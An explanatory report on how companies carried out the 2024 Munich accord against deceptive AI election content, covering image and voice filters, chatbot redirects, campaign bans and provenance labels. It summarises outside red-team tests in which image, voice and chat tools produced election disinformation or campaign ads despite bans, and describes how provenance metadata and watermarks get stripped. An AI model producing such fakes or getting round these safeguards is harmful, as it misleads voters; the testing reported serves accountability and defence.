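# What technology companies reported doing under the 2024 Munich AI elections accord

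## What the companies promised

The AI Elections Accord is a voluntary agreement among technology companies about AI-made fakes that could mislead voters. Its full title is "A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections". Twenty companies announced it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), a post from the same day by the company's president, Brad Smith, lists them: the social media companies Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and LinkedIn; the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection AI, Stability AI and ElevenLabs; the larger technology companies Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Adobe; the security firms TrendMicro and McAfee; and three others, Arm, TruePic and Nota. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists seven more, for a total of 27: Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia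 and ZEFR.

Smith saw two parts of the industry coming together. OpenAI, ElevenLabs and others make tools that can produce fakes, while TikTok, X and others run services where fakes can spread. Microsoft does both. A few signatories, such as the chip designer Arm, do neither directly. Midjourney, which had a popular image generator, did not sign, as O'Brien and Swenson noted in their Associated Press report, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). They counted X's signing among the day's biggest surprises because Elon Musk had sharply cut the company's content moderation teams.

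### A faked voice in New Hampshire

The accord came when it did because more than 40 countries, with over four billion people, were due to vote in 2024. Smith wrote that by the end of 2023 deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images of real people) had become a common topic in the world's capitals, and that "too few people were doing enough" about them.

People in Munich had a recent example in mind, a robocall from less than four weeks earlier. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters answered calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to "save your vote for the November election". *Forfeiture Order* (2024), from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, describes how the calls were made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, and an acquaintance used software on ElevenLabs'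 website to turn it into Biden's voice, for $150. A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 that evening. The caller ID showed the number of a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The next day, the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office said in *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) that the voice appeared to be artificial.

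The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September. But in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 criminal charges, half for voter suppression and half for impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had admitted making the calls and described them as a warning about AI.

ElevenLabs signed the accord, but the robocall fits the agreement less well than its fame suggests. It travelled over the telephone network, where social media companies could not have detected it and people answering the phone could not have seen a label. The most likely place to stop it was the voice tool, which could have refused the request.

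Other fakes from this period were closer to what the platforms handle. In *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Bond (2024) cited audio in which a leading candidate in Slovakia's September 2023 election seemed to claim to be rigging the vote. Smith mentioned several deepfake videos of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister.

### What the accord covers

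In the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), the companies defined "Deceptive AI Election Content" as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that deceptively fake or alter how a candidate, an election official or another important figure in an election looks, sounds or acts, or that give voters false information about when, where or how they may lawfully vote.

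This wording limits what the accord covers. AI must have made the item, which excludes "cheapfakes", clips that someone slowed down or cut misleadingly with ordinary editing software, although the companies acknowledged that these can do the same damage. The item must also be convincing, which rules out an obvious cartoon, and it must be sound, video or a picture.

That last condition leaves out written text. The definition therefore doesn't cover a chatbot's written answer that gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, even though that is false information about how to vote. Governing (2024), a magazine for state and local officials, pointed out the gap within weeks, as did the Brennan Center (2024), a policy institute at New York University's law school. Several companies later described redirects, which are chatbot messages that send a user with a voting question to an official or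 nonpartisan source. Redirects are mostly aimed at a risk that the signatories had left out of their definition.

The accord covers only large public platforms and "open foundational models", which are general-purpose models that a developer lets others download and adapt. It excludes models and demos for research, as well as models primarily for business customers, on the reasoning that these present different risks. The commitments apply to a company only where they are relevant to the services it offers, according to the launch page of the Munich Security Conference (2024).

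Strictly, the accord's text covers open models, although Governing reported, in its account of the views of the Brennan Center's Lawrence Norden, that the accord does not mention unsecured open-source systems. Norden still had a point on the substance, because no commitment restricts the release of open models, and the Brennan Center observed that a company that gives a model away cannot know what people do with it.

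### The eight commitments

The text opens with seven broad goals and then lists eight steps for the companies to take "through 2024". Some of the firmer phrases that reached the newspapers, such as "swift and proportionate responses", stand among the goals. In plain words, the companies agreed to these steps:

1. Support technology that can identify realistic AI-made images or certify where content came from, and keep investing in it. For the realistic audio, video and images that users generate, companies would be "working toward" attaching machine-readable information, "as appropriate".
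2. Assess the models in scope for the risk that people will use them to make deceptive election content. The text sets no method for this and no duty to publish the results.
3. "Seeking to detect" such content on their own platforms. This "might include" detection software, a way for creators to declare AI use, or a channel for the public to report fakes.
4. "Seeking to appropriately address" what they detect, with due regard for free expression and particular care for satire, art, education and political speech. Publishing a policy and adding context to AI-made items are among the things this "may include".
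5. Share good practice with one another, and be "exploring pathways" to share tools and technical signals when an incident occurs.
6. Be open with the public about how they handle such content, "for instance" by publishing their policies.
7. Continue to talk with civil society groups, academics and other experts.
8. Support efforts to teach the public about AI fakes, for example through education campaigns or open-source tools.

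The first commitment relies on provenance, information about where a file came from and how it was made or edited. The companies repeatedly mention two techniques for recording it, Content Credentials and watermarks. Content Credentials are signed provenance data attached to a file under a standard from the C2PA, an industry coalition. Watermarks are visible or hidden signals placed in the content itself.

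The wording of this list gives the companies wide discretion. "Seeking to detect" is a promise of effort, so a platform that ran a weak detector and missed most fakes would have kept its word. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, made the same point to Governing: "Seeking is one thing, doing is another." The phrase "might include" makes the concrete measures optional, so a company may adopt one, several or none. "Appropriately" leaves the response to the company's own judgment, and an earlier passage in the text ties all the commitments to the signatories' "own policies and practices". Two platforms could therefore treat the same fake in opposite ways and both comply with the accord.

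The companies also did not promise to take anything down. The Brennan Center's early commentary described the pledges as including removal of deceptive content "when needed", but the word "removal" does not appear in the commitments, and O'Brien and Swenson reported correctly that the companies were not committing to ban or remove deepfakes. Some companies made further promises separately. Smith wrote that Microsoft would remove such material from LinkedIn and its gaming network, set up an appeals process and publish an annual transparency report. A reader checking whether Microsoft kept its promises in 2024 has to look at Smith's post as well as the accord, because the post is much more specific.

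The companies committed to these steps only through the end of 2024. Bangladesh, Taiwan, Pakistan and Indonesia had already voted when the accord was signed. The text sets no reporting schedule, measure of success or penalty, and it gives outsiders no right to check the companies' work. A company could reasonably claim to have met the sixth commitment, on transparency, by publishing one policy page. Many companies later reported on their work, some of them in a September 2024 progress update on the accord's website, but the Brennan Center noted in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that nothing required them to. These were self-reports, meaning each company's own account of its actions, unchecked by any outsider.

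### Measures older than the accord

The companies were already doing much of what they promised in Munich. Bond wrote that the agreement "largely outlines initiatives that are already underway", and the conference's launch page described it as building on the companies' ongoing work.

Google was the first to announce an advertising rule. Its *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) required verified election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content from mid-November 2023. On 7 November, *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections* (Smith and Hutson, 2023) described a service that would let campaigns attach Content Credentials to their own images and videos, a team to advise campaigns on AI, and a plan to show reputable sources in Bing searches for voting information. Meta announced its own advertising rule the next day, to apply worldwide from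 1 January 2024, as Klepper reported in *Meta updates AI deepfake policy for political ads* (2023). *How Meta Is Planning for Elections in 2024* (Clegg, 2023) said that advertisers had to disclose, among other things, any realistic image, video or recording that had been digitally made or altered to show a real person saying or doing something they had not. Social Media Today confirmed that the rule took effect.

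Google's *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* (2023), published in December, set out plans to restrict the election questions that its chatbot Bard and its AI search would answer, and to make YouTube creators disclose realistic synthetic video. On 15 January 2024, a month before Munich, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its image generator DALL·E declined requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. The same post covered Content Credentials on DALL·E 3 images and a redirect from ChatGPT to CanIVote.org, a voting information site. Meta said on 6 February that it would label AI-made images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the coming months. Anthropic published its election plans in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) on the day of the signing, and said the work had begun the previous July.

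A company could report a measure under the accord even if the accord had not caused it. DALL·E's refusals were in place before the signing. Microsoft had already announced its credentials service in November 2023 but was still preparing to launch it when it signed, so the accord may have affected how fast or how widely the company offered it. Even measures that first appeared after the signing had other possible causes. About half of the signatories had made similar promises to the White House in July 2023, the European Union was preparing its AI Act, and lawmakers in about 32 US states had introduced bills on election deepfakes since the start of 2024.

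Smith placed the start of the companies' joint work around the turn of the year, so the talks may have influenced what some of them announced in January and early February, before the accord was signed, but they can hardly explain Google's rule from the previous September.

One signatory, GitHub, tied a specific change to the accord. In *2024 is the biggest global election year in history* (2024), the code-hosting company, which joined after Munich, wrote that it had updated its acceptable use policies "in line with this commitment" to address tools for making synthetic media for disinformation. This is GitHub's own explanation, but it names the accord as a reason for the change, which companies could not do for measures they took in 2023, before the accord existed.

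### First reactions

Advocacy groups mostly welcomed the accord's intention but were skeptical of the rest of it. Public Citizen's *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI* (2024) called self-policing helpful but "not enough", and the group wanted companies to hold back text-to-video tools until adequate safeguards existed. OpenAI had shown such a tool the day before the signing. Nicole Gill, director of Accountable Tech (2024), said voters needed labels on AI content "yesterday".

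The harshest response came from Free Press, a media advocacy group. Its Nora Benavidez said in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) that technology companies commit to vague standards at every election and then fall short. Free Press had counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped between November 2022 and November 2023, when the companies also laid off more than 40,000 people, many of them in content moderation and safety. If the accord's standard is each company's own policies, then a company that has weakened its policies has also reduced its commitments under the accord.

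The companies' main answer was that no single firm could solve the problem. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told the Associated Press that no one company, government or civil society organization could deal with the technology alone, and told NPR that AI content moves quickly from one platform to the next. Smith went further, arguing that it would be improper for the industry to protect elections by itself, since "no one elected any tech executive". These are good reasons to act together, but they do not explain why the joint promises had to be so loose. Clegg came nearer to an explanation when he said that each company had its own content policies and that the accord was not meant to put a "straitjacket" on everybody. O'Brien and Swenson were more critical, suggesting that the vagueness probably helped to win over such a varied group of companies.

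Bruegel's *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024), from the Brussels economics think tank, contains the best defense of the deal. It accepts that the complaints about vague and voluntary terms are valid but calls them "beside the point" because nobody had a complete solution in February 2024, and there was no time to put one into binding rules before that year's elections. That argument holds for legislation but is less persuasive about reporting, which needs no new technology. The Brennan Center asked at the time for monthly figures, including how much AI-generated content each company had removed and how often it had blocked users from creating election material. A company with the systems to enforce its policies could have counted both.

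## Refusing candidate images and redirecting voting questions

OpenAI and Meta each published one figure of the kind the Brennan Center had asked for, both after the US election. On 8 November 2024, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 requests to generate DALL·E images of five politicians in the month before Election Day: Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, their running mates JD Vance and Tim Walz, and President Biden. Clegg wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* that Meta had rejected 590,000 requests for images of the same five people in the same month from Imagine, its similar tool.

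Neither company reported how many requests for images of these politicians it received in total, or how many images got through. ChatGPT would have stopped nearly all such requests if users made 260,000 of them, but only about one in twenty if they made five million. One person who tried ten times could add ten refusals to the total, so the number of people involved may be much smaller than the number of refusals. The totals also do not distinguish requests by intent. OpenAI's rule applied to pictures of any real person, so a request for a birthday card with Biden on it would have counted the same as a request for a picture of a fake arrest.

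The two tools had different users and Clegg did not explain how Meta counted, so Meta's higher number doesn't show that its filter was stricter or its users more dishonest. Both figures are good evidence that the companies had working filters in the last month of the campaign, but not of how well those filters worked.

Outside testers can calculate how often a tool fails because they know how many requests they sent. Early in 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, wrote 40 text prompts on election themes and tried them on four image tools. CCDH's *Fake Image Factories* reported that the tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. Three of the tools came from signatories: ChatGPT Plus from OpenAI, Image Creator from Microsoft and DreamStudio from Stability AI. The fourth was Midjourney. CCDH was looking for failures, so the 41% figure does not show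 how often ordinary users received disinformation, and a single round of tests could not show whether the tools improved before November.

### Eighteen weeks of prompts

In a much larger test, reported in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) sent the same 400 prompts to three image services every week for 18 weeks. The test ran from 4 August to the end of November 2024, covering the last three months of the campaign.

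The researchers wanted requests that resembled real political discussion, so they started from headlines on 31 news sites of high and low quality. They chose 25 headlines for each of eight politicians: the five in the companies' counts, plus Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear, who were then possible running mates for Harris. When a politician had too few headlines, they took headlines about the party's presidential candidate and changed the name. They did this for all 25 of Walz's headlines. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, turned each of the 200 headlines into a description of a photograph, then wrote a second version in slightly different words.

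Each service received 7,200 requests. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 blocked 1,227 of them, or 17.0%. Stability AI's Stable Image Core blocked 1,063, or 14.8%. StarryAI, an art-focused service whose maker had not signed the accord, blocked none.

Those totals are misleading for both OpenAI and Stability AI. They make the two companies look much alike, with filters that let through more than four in five requests.

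Besides blocking some requests, OpenAI's system automatically rewrote each prompt before DALL·E 3 drew anything, and users could not switch this off. Every prompt in the study named a politician, but only 1% still did after the rewriting, and most of those used Vance as a first name, as in "a man named Vance". A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a request for "a Caucasian male politician" in the same scene. The user still got a picture of roughly the scene described, but the model had no instruction to draw Walz. The 17% figure therefore greatly understates how often OpenAI's system interfered with requests for a candidate's image. Greene and colleagues judged that the rewriting effectively limited the model's usefulness for political deepfakes in their study, although they measured changes to the prompts and did not score the finished pictures for likeness.

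Stability AI blocked 14.8% of prompts overall, but its rate changed sharply during the study. It blocked almost nothing until the end of October, when its rate jumped to about 64%, some 85 times that of the week before, and stayed high until two weeks after the election. The rate reached 96% for politicians on the two presidential tickets, against 31.5% for the others. Blocking 64% of 400 weekly prompts comes to about 256 a week, so four such weeks account for nearly all of the company's 1,063 blocks. A test of the service in mid-October would have missed the strict filter for politicians that was in place a week or two later.

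The researchers saw no clear policy change that explained the jump. Stability AI had changed its written rules much earlier. CNN's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds* quoted a spokesperson saying that the company had explicitly prohibited the creation of disinformation from 1 March 2024 and was still implementing the policy. A ban on disinformation is narrower than a ban on pictures of politicians, so the company could allow many of the study's prompts without breaking its own rule. But it evidently could block candidates' names, and it did so for about four of the 18 weeks.

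OpenAI's weekly blocking rate was steadier, generally between 15% and 20%, but the prompts it blocked varied. Of the prompts it blocked at least once, it blocked about 82% in fewer than half of the weeks. It blocked only one prompt every time, a scene drawn from a Newsmax headline that accused Harris of staging a coup against Biden. When one of the two companies blocked a prompt, the other blocked it in only about 10% of cases. Some of this disagreement probably comes from OpenAI's rewriting of prompts, since the two image models did not receive the same words.

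The researchers tested the services through their APIs, which developers use to build a model into their own software. They did not test ChatGPT, which had its own safeguards for refusing such requests, so the 17% can't be combined with OpenAI's 250,000 refusals to calculate how many requests ChatGPT received. Many of the prompts also described harmless events such as a rally or a speech, and the accord does not forbid generating those images. Microsoft, a signatory, supported the project, but the researchers did not test its Image Creator.

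StarryAI, which never signed the accord, blocked none of the researchers' requests for pictures of candidates. The result still has some bearing on the accord because the researchers tested StarryAI with a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL, an open model released by Stability AI, a signatory.

### Cloned voices and the generator on X

ElevenLabs banned the account that had used its software to make the fake Biden robocall, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). At the time, the company's website allowed users to clone a politician's voice for humor or mockery if listeners could clearly tell it was parody.

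For the 2024 elections, ElevenLabs introduced "no-go voices", a safeguard meant to stop users from creating voices that mimic candidates for president or prime minister, starting with the United States and Britain. When a user uploads a recording of a voice to clone, the company's software screens it for protected voices before making the clone. Unlike a filter on prompts, this check works on the sound of the voice, whatever name the user gives it. According to ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections*, the safeguard covered hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities. ElevenLabs now also uses a "Voice CAPTCHA", which compares the uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a text aloud.

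The company's entry in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) describes these protections but gives no number of blocked attempts. In May 2024, CCDH's independent study of voice tools, *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), reported that 80% of its tests had produced convincing audio of damaging statements, on subjects such as election fraud and bomb threats. Some companies appeared not to have tried to block politicians' voices, but other companies' tools had effectively blocked particular politicians, so blocking was already practical in the spring of 2024 for companies that wanted to do it.

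X, by contrast, gave users an image generator with relatively few restrictions in August 2024, six months after signing the accord. NPR (2024) described an image that appeared to show Trump and Harris holding weapons, although the tool did not render Harris's face well and its pictures had signs of AI, such as garbled text. Eddie Perez, a former director of information integrity at Twitter, asked why anybody would release such a tool two and a half months before a major election.

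X could do this without clearly violating the accord, because none of the eight commitments requires a company to refuse requests for pictures of candidates. OpenAI chose to make DALL·E refuse such requests, and ElevenLabs chose to block some voices, within the accord's loose terms.

### Image rules since 2024

OpenAI has since dropped the rule behind its 250,000 refusals. On 25 March 2025 it released a new image generator as part of GPT-4o, along with a safety document, *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025). In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, the programmer Willison (2025) quoted the company's announcement that it would no longer block images of adult public figures. It would still try to block photorealistic images of public figures who are minors, and anything that broke its rules on violence, hateful imagery and similar subjects. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

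OpenAI argued that the old block had also prevented educational, historical, satirical and political uses. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang of OpenAI added that the company did not want to decide who was "important enough" for special treatment. The argument about satire is fair, and the accord asks for particular care with political speech. But an opt-out list requires the politician, rather than the company, to act, and a candidate for a county office may not know the list exists.

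OpenAI's usage policies still prohibit political deepfakes of real people, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a 2026 model. A language model first screens the request. A second model then checks the text and any uploaded picture, and later the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts it wrote to break its political rules, and judged the results itself. Prohibited images got through in 0.35% of cases for one version of the model and 0.71% for another, compared with 1.06% for the previous model, but the differences were not statistically significant.

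On 20 October 2026, OpenAI also announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now answers requests for scenes of election interference, or for images that may discourage voting, with cartoon-style illustrations instead of realistic pictures. An outside test supports this account. Earlier in the year, the Brennan Center had found that every tool it tried could produce convincing false election content. It repeated its image tests that October, and Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reported that ChatGPT now consistently drew cartoons in response to prompts about election fraud. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements at only one of the companies behind the six generators they retested.

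The other companies have published less about candidates' images. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, compared their positions that June:

- Google's elections page did not discuss specific safeguards against deceptive images from its generators.
- Meta's 2026 election statement had no information about safeguards in Meta AI, although the terms for its Llama models prohibit disinformation.
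- Microsoft did not appear to have updated its earlier election commitments.
- xAI, the developer of X's chatbot Grok, had no clear election policies.
- Anthropic still offered no models that generate images, video or audio.

Meta seems to have become less strict. In April 2026 Meta AI refused a request for a fake executive order on mail voting, but Ahmed reported that it drew one in October, with some of the text garbled.

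### Voting questions

Chatbots' written answers fall outside the accord's definition, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all limited them in 2024. They had reason to do so, since testers judged half of the responses inaccurate in a test of five models, including one from each of these companies, that Proof News reported in *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*.

ChatGPT continued to direct US voters to CanIVote.org, and from May 2024 it also directed people with questions about voting in the European election to the European Parliament's site. OpenAI counted roughly 1 million responses that referred people to CanIVote.org in the month before the US election. On Election Day and the day after, ChatGPT referred people who asked about results to news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters in around 2 million more responses.

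Those figures count messages, and OpenAI did not report how many people followed the link. Meta published click figures for a different product, the voting reminders at the top of Facebook and Instagram feeds. During the US general election, people saw these reminders more than 1 billion times and clicked through to government websites more than 20 million times, or about two clicks per hundred views. Someone who has just asked a chatbot where to vote is probably more likely to click than someone scrolling through a feed, but outsiders can't confirm this without OpenAI's click figures.

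Meta AI had to include links to authoritative sources when it answered questions about when and how to vote. On Election Day, it also referred people to other sources for certain questions about candidates and results until several news organizations had projected a winner.

Google went further by restricting responses to election-related queries in Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard, and in many of its other consumer AI products. A chatbot that doesn't answer can't mislead voters about a deadline or help them find it. Google has since relaxed these restrictions. Bernard found that by June 2026, Gemini and the search engine's AI Mode were answering election questions, though ordinary Google search still left out AI-written content for them.

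Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, used a pop-up to direct US users to TurboVote, a service of the nonpartisan organization Democracy Works, when software identified a question about voting. Anthropic said in February 2024 that it did this because its models could invent facts and it did not retrain them often enough to keep up with particular elections. When France called a snap election that summer, Claude could not give accurate information about the new timing because its training data ended in April. Anthropic responded by telling users more clearly when the model's knowledge ended.

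### Campaign bans and what they caught

OpenAI and Anthropic also prohibited political campaigning with their tools. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) stated that nobody could use Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue, run targeted campaigns, or solicit votes or donations. OpenAI banned applications for campaigning and lobbying because it did not yet know how persuasive its models could be.

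On 15 January 2024, the day OpenAI published its election plans, Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, tested the company's ban. Using an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription and no special tricks, a researcher took about five minutes to obtain campaign ads aimed at particular kinds of voter. The test shows that the ban was largely unenforced that day, but it was one person's trial a month before the accord, so it doesn't show how well OpenAI enforced the ban later in the year.

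Anthropic gave more detail about enforcement than most companies. *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), published that December, reported about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the year, from warnings to bans for repeat offenders. Elections made up less than 0.5% of the use of its products, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. In about two-thirds of the election conversations in election week, users asked for explanation or analysis of politics. A small share broke the rules, mostly because users sought campaign material. Because Anthropic published percentages without totals, the 100 actions could mean that violations were rare or that the company caught few of them.

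The company also tested Claude before the elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, Britain, France and the European Union. It ran more than a dozen rounds with outside policy experts, who looked for inaccurate answers, unequal treatment of candidates and harmful requests that Claude failed to refuse. During the US election period it checked Claude's responses to false narratives every day. Its October and December posts describe this work but give no pass rates.

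Anthropic published test results in *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026). The company gave its models 300 harmful election requests, which they should decline, and 300 legitimate ones, which they should carry out. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion with fake personas or invented content, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%.

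The legitimate requests included creating campaign content, which the 2024 policy had largely prohibited. Writing a candidate's leaflet would have broken that policy but passed the 2026 test, so the new scores don't measure whether Claude follows the old policy better. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. It still bans mass campaign messaging for or against a candidate, but it lets campaigns use its tools for planning, translation and everyday writing.

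Anthropic's scores also measure whether Claude helped or refused when it should have, not whether its facts were right. In the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, Claude and five other chatbots consistently declined to endorse false claims about elections. But while correctly rejecting the idea that a bribed election worker could rig a result, Claude said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

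## Labeling AI content and tracing its origin

Refusing a request can only prevent an image from being made. The signatories relied mainly on provenance signals and labels for the pictures, video and audio that their tools did produce. A voter sees a label only if several companies, and sometimes the person who posts the file, cooperate.

Suppose someone in 2024 used DALL·E 3 to make a realistic picture of ballot papers in a dumpster and posted it on Instagram. OpenAI's software would have attached a record of the picture's origin when it created the file. Instagram could then have labeled the post if its software found a signal it recognized or if the user declared that AI had made the picture.

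Some AI generators do not mark their output. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), which compared seven AI developers, found no watermark on images from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Companies that do mark their output may make exceptions. OpenAI attached Content Credentials to videos from its Sora app in 2025, but the version for software developers added neither credentials nor a visible watermark, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

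Users can also lose the record by accident. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* described a quick test in which Sora's download button kept a video's credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that cropping an AI video, or saving it to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere, could remove the metadata. In early 2024, OpenAI wrote on its help site that metadata was "not a silver bullet", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI joins Meta in labeling AI generated images*. A screenshot could remove it, and most social media platforms deleted it from uploaded images. When the companies signed the accord, the dumpster picture could therefore easily have lost its record on upload, even if the user wasn't trying to remove it.

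A platform may also read the record without showing users anything. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the work on Content Credentials, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

Labeling then depends on users disclosing that they used AI, and someone who wants voters to believe the ballots were discarded has a reason not to disclose it.

### Signed metadata and hidden watermarks

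Content Credentials are a record stored in the same file as the picture. They can include the name of the camera that took a photo, the software that edited it or the AI system that made it. The company whose product creates the file adds a cryptographic signature based on both the picture and the record. If someone later changes either one, the signature no longer matches, and software can detect the change. The Washington Post checked its Sora clip this way before uploading it and found the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

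The signature makes a record hard to forge, but the record is still easy to delete. Google's description of Content Credentials as "tamper-evident" is therefore more accurate than the Post's "tamperproof". A valid credential is good evidence of where a picture came from, but a picture without one could be a genuine photo or a screenshot of a DALL·E image.

SynthID, Google's watermark, is a pattern in the picture itself that people can't see but a matching detector can find. Because the watermark isn't stored in the metadata, it can survive on a platform that discards metadata. For text, Google's software steers the model's choice of tokens, the word fragments from which it builds sentences, into a pattern that marks the text as AI-generated.

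OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images* explains that a watermark usually carries less information than signed metadata but may last longer. EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union publication, reported that heavy compression or editing could still defeat Google's watermark detector, and that the detector had missed a Google-made image in a photograph of a screen. Gemini recognized Google-made images after the visible watermark was gone in all five tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Five tests are too few to give a reliable success rate.

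Anyone can read Content Credentials with a free online tool, but reading a hidden watermark requires a detector designed to recognize its pattern. Several companies built their own systems, which AIhub's *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* (2025) called "model specific" solutions. Google gave journalists and other early testers a public-facing detector in 2025, then began adding it to Gemini, Chrome and Search. Voters could not use those tools during the 2024 campaign to check an image for Google's watermark.

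### What the companies reported in 2024

OpenAI reported in the AI Elections Accord's progress update that it had begun adding Content Credentials to all images from DALL·E 3, in ChatGPT and through its API. It had also added watermarking to Voice Engine, a voice-copying model it had not released to the public.

In a case study for the Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that develops industry guidance, OpenAI noted that metadata helps viewers only where a browser or platform supports it, and that a motivated person can evade watermarks fairly easily. It therefore built a classifier, a model that estimates from the image itself whether DALL·E 3 made it. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier identified 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI supports C2PA standard for AI images and publishes classifier*.

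Even at those rates, the classifier could wrongly flag many real photos on a large platform. If 100 of every 10,000 uploaded images came from DALL·E 3 and the rest were ordinary photos, it would catch 98 of the 100 but could also flag almost 50 real photos, in which case about a third of its warnings would be wrong. The classifier performed worse on images from competitors such as Midjourney.

OpenAI gave researchers access to its image classifier in May 2024 but held it back from platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI told Sherwood News that the company needed to understand the tool better before it was "let loose in the wild". One concern was that it might work differently on images from non-Western countries. The caution was reasonable, but it meant the classifier probably had little effect on what voters saw that year. Adobe told US Senator Mark Warner in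 a letter, summarized by the Brennan Center, that it did not think detection tools were accurate enough yet and was concentrating on provenance instead.

Google extended SynthID to cover text, audio, images and video. YouTube introduced the disclosure rule for creators that Google had announced in December 2023, and put a label in the description of disclosed videos. Election-related videos also got a more prominent label on the video player. Google already required disclosure in advertising, and it began generating the notice itself for some YouTube election ad formats. By September 2024, Google had joined the C2PA's steering committee but was still "actively exploring" how to use Content Credentials in Search, Ads and YouTube.

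Meta had put a visible "Imagined with AI" label and an invisible watermark on photorealistic images from its own generator since 2023. In May 2024 it began labeling images from other companies' generators when it detected "industry-shared signals". It also gave users a way to declare AI content, and required them to declare photorealistic video and realistic audio that had been digitally created or altered. The requirement did not mention still images, so the person who posted the ballots picture would not have had to declare it, and the label would have depended on Meta's software finding a signal in the file.

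In September, less than two months before the US election, Meta moved the "AI info" label into a post's menu when it detected that AI tools had edited the content but not generated it. One argument for the change is that minor edits, such as removing a speck of dust from a photo, don't fake anything. But an edit can also mislead, for example by putting a weapon in a candidate's hand, and viewers would then have to open the menu to find the label.

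Microsoft added Content Credentials to images from Bing Image Creator. It also launched a pilot of the credentials service it had announced in 2023, which was open to news organizations as well as campaigns and included an app developed with Truepic. The service lets the public check that real footage is authentic, rather than marking fakes. Truepic argued that it also makes genuine recordings harder to dismiss as AI. The benefit depends on how many campaigns sign their material, and neither company gave a number in the progress update.

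TikTok and LinkedIn began reading Content Credentials that year. LinkedIn showed a "Cr" icon that members could click to see a file's history. TikTok labeled AI content that it recognized from the credentials, and attached credentials to content made on TikTok. It also reported that more than 37 million creators had used its tool for declaring AI content, but did not estimate how many others posted AI content without declaring it.

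### Meta's figure of less than 1%

After the US election, Clegg wrote that the risks of AI in that year's elections "did not materialize in a significant way" on Meta's services. As evidence, he reported that ratings on AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. The figure covers the election periods for the major votes Meta listed, including those in the United States, India, Indonesia, Mexico and the European Union.

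The 1% is therefore a share of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated, not of all posts, all political posts or all AI content. An AI-made post counted toward it only if the post came to a fact-checker's attention, received a rating and was recognized as AI. If a fact-checker rated a fake as false without realizing that AI had made it, the fake would have counted as misinformation but not as AI content.

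The figure also does not measure how often people saw AI content, since a fake with five million views and one with fifty could each account for one rating. Many harmless or unchecked AI images would not appear in it. Clegg's wording also suggests that the numerator covers only AI content about politics and social topics, while the denominator covers "all" fact-checked misinformation. If so, ratings on other subjects, such as false health cures, would have made AI's share look smaller.

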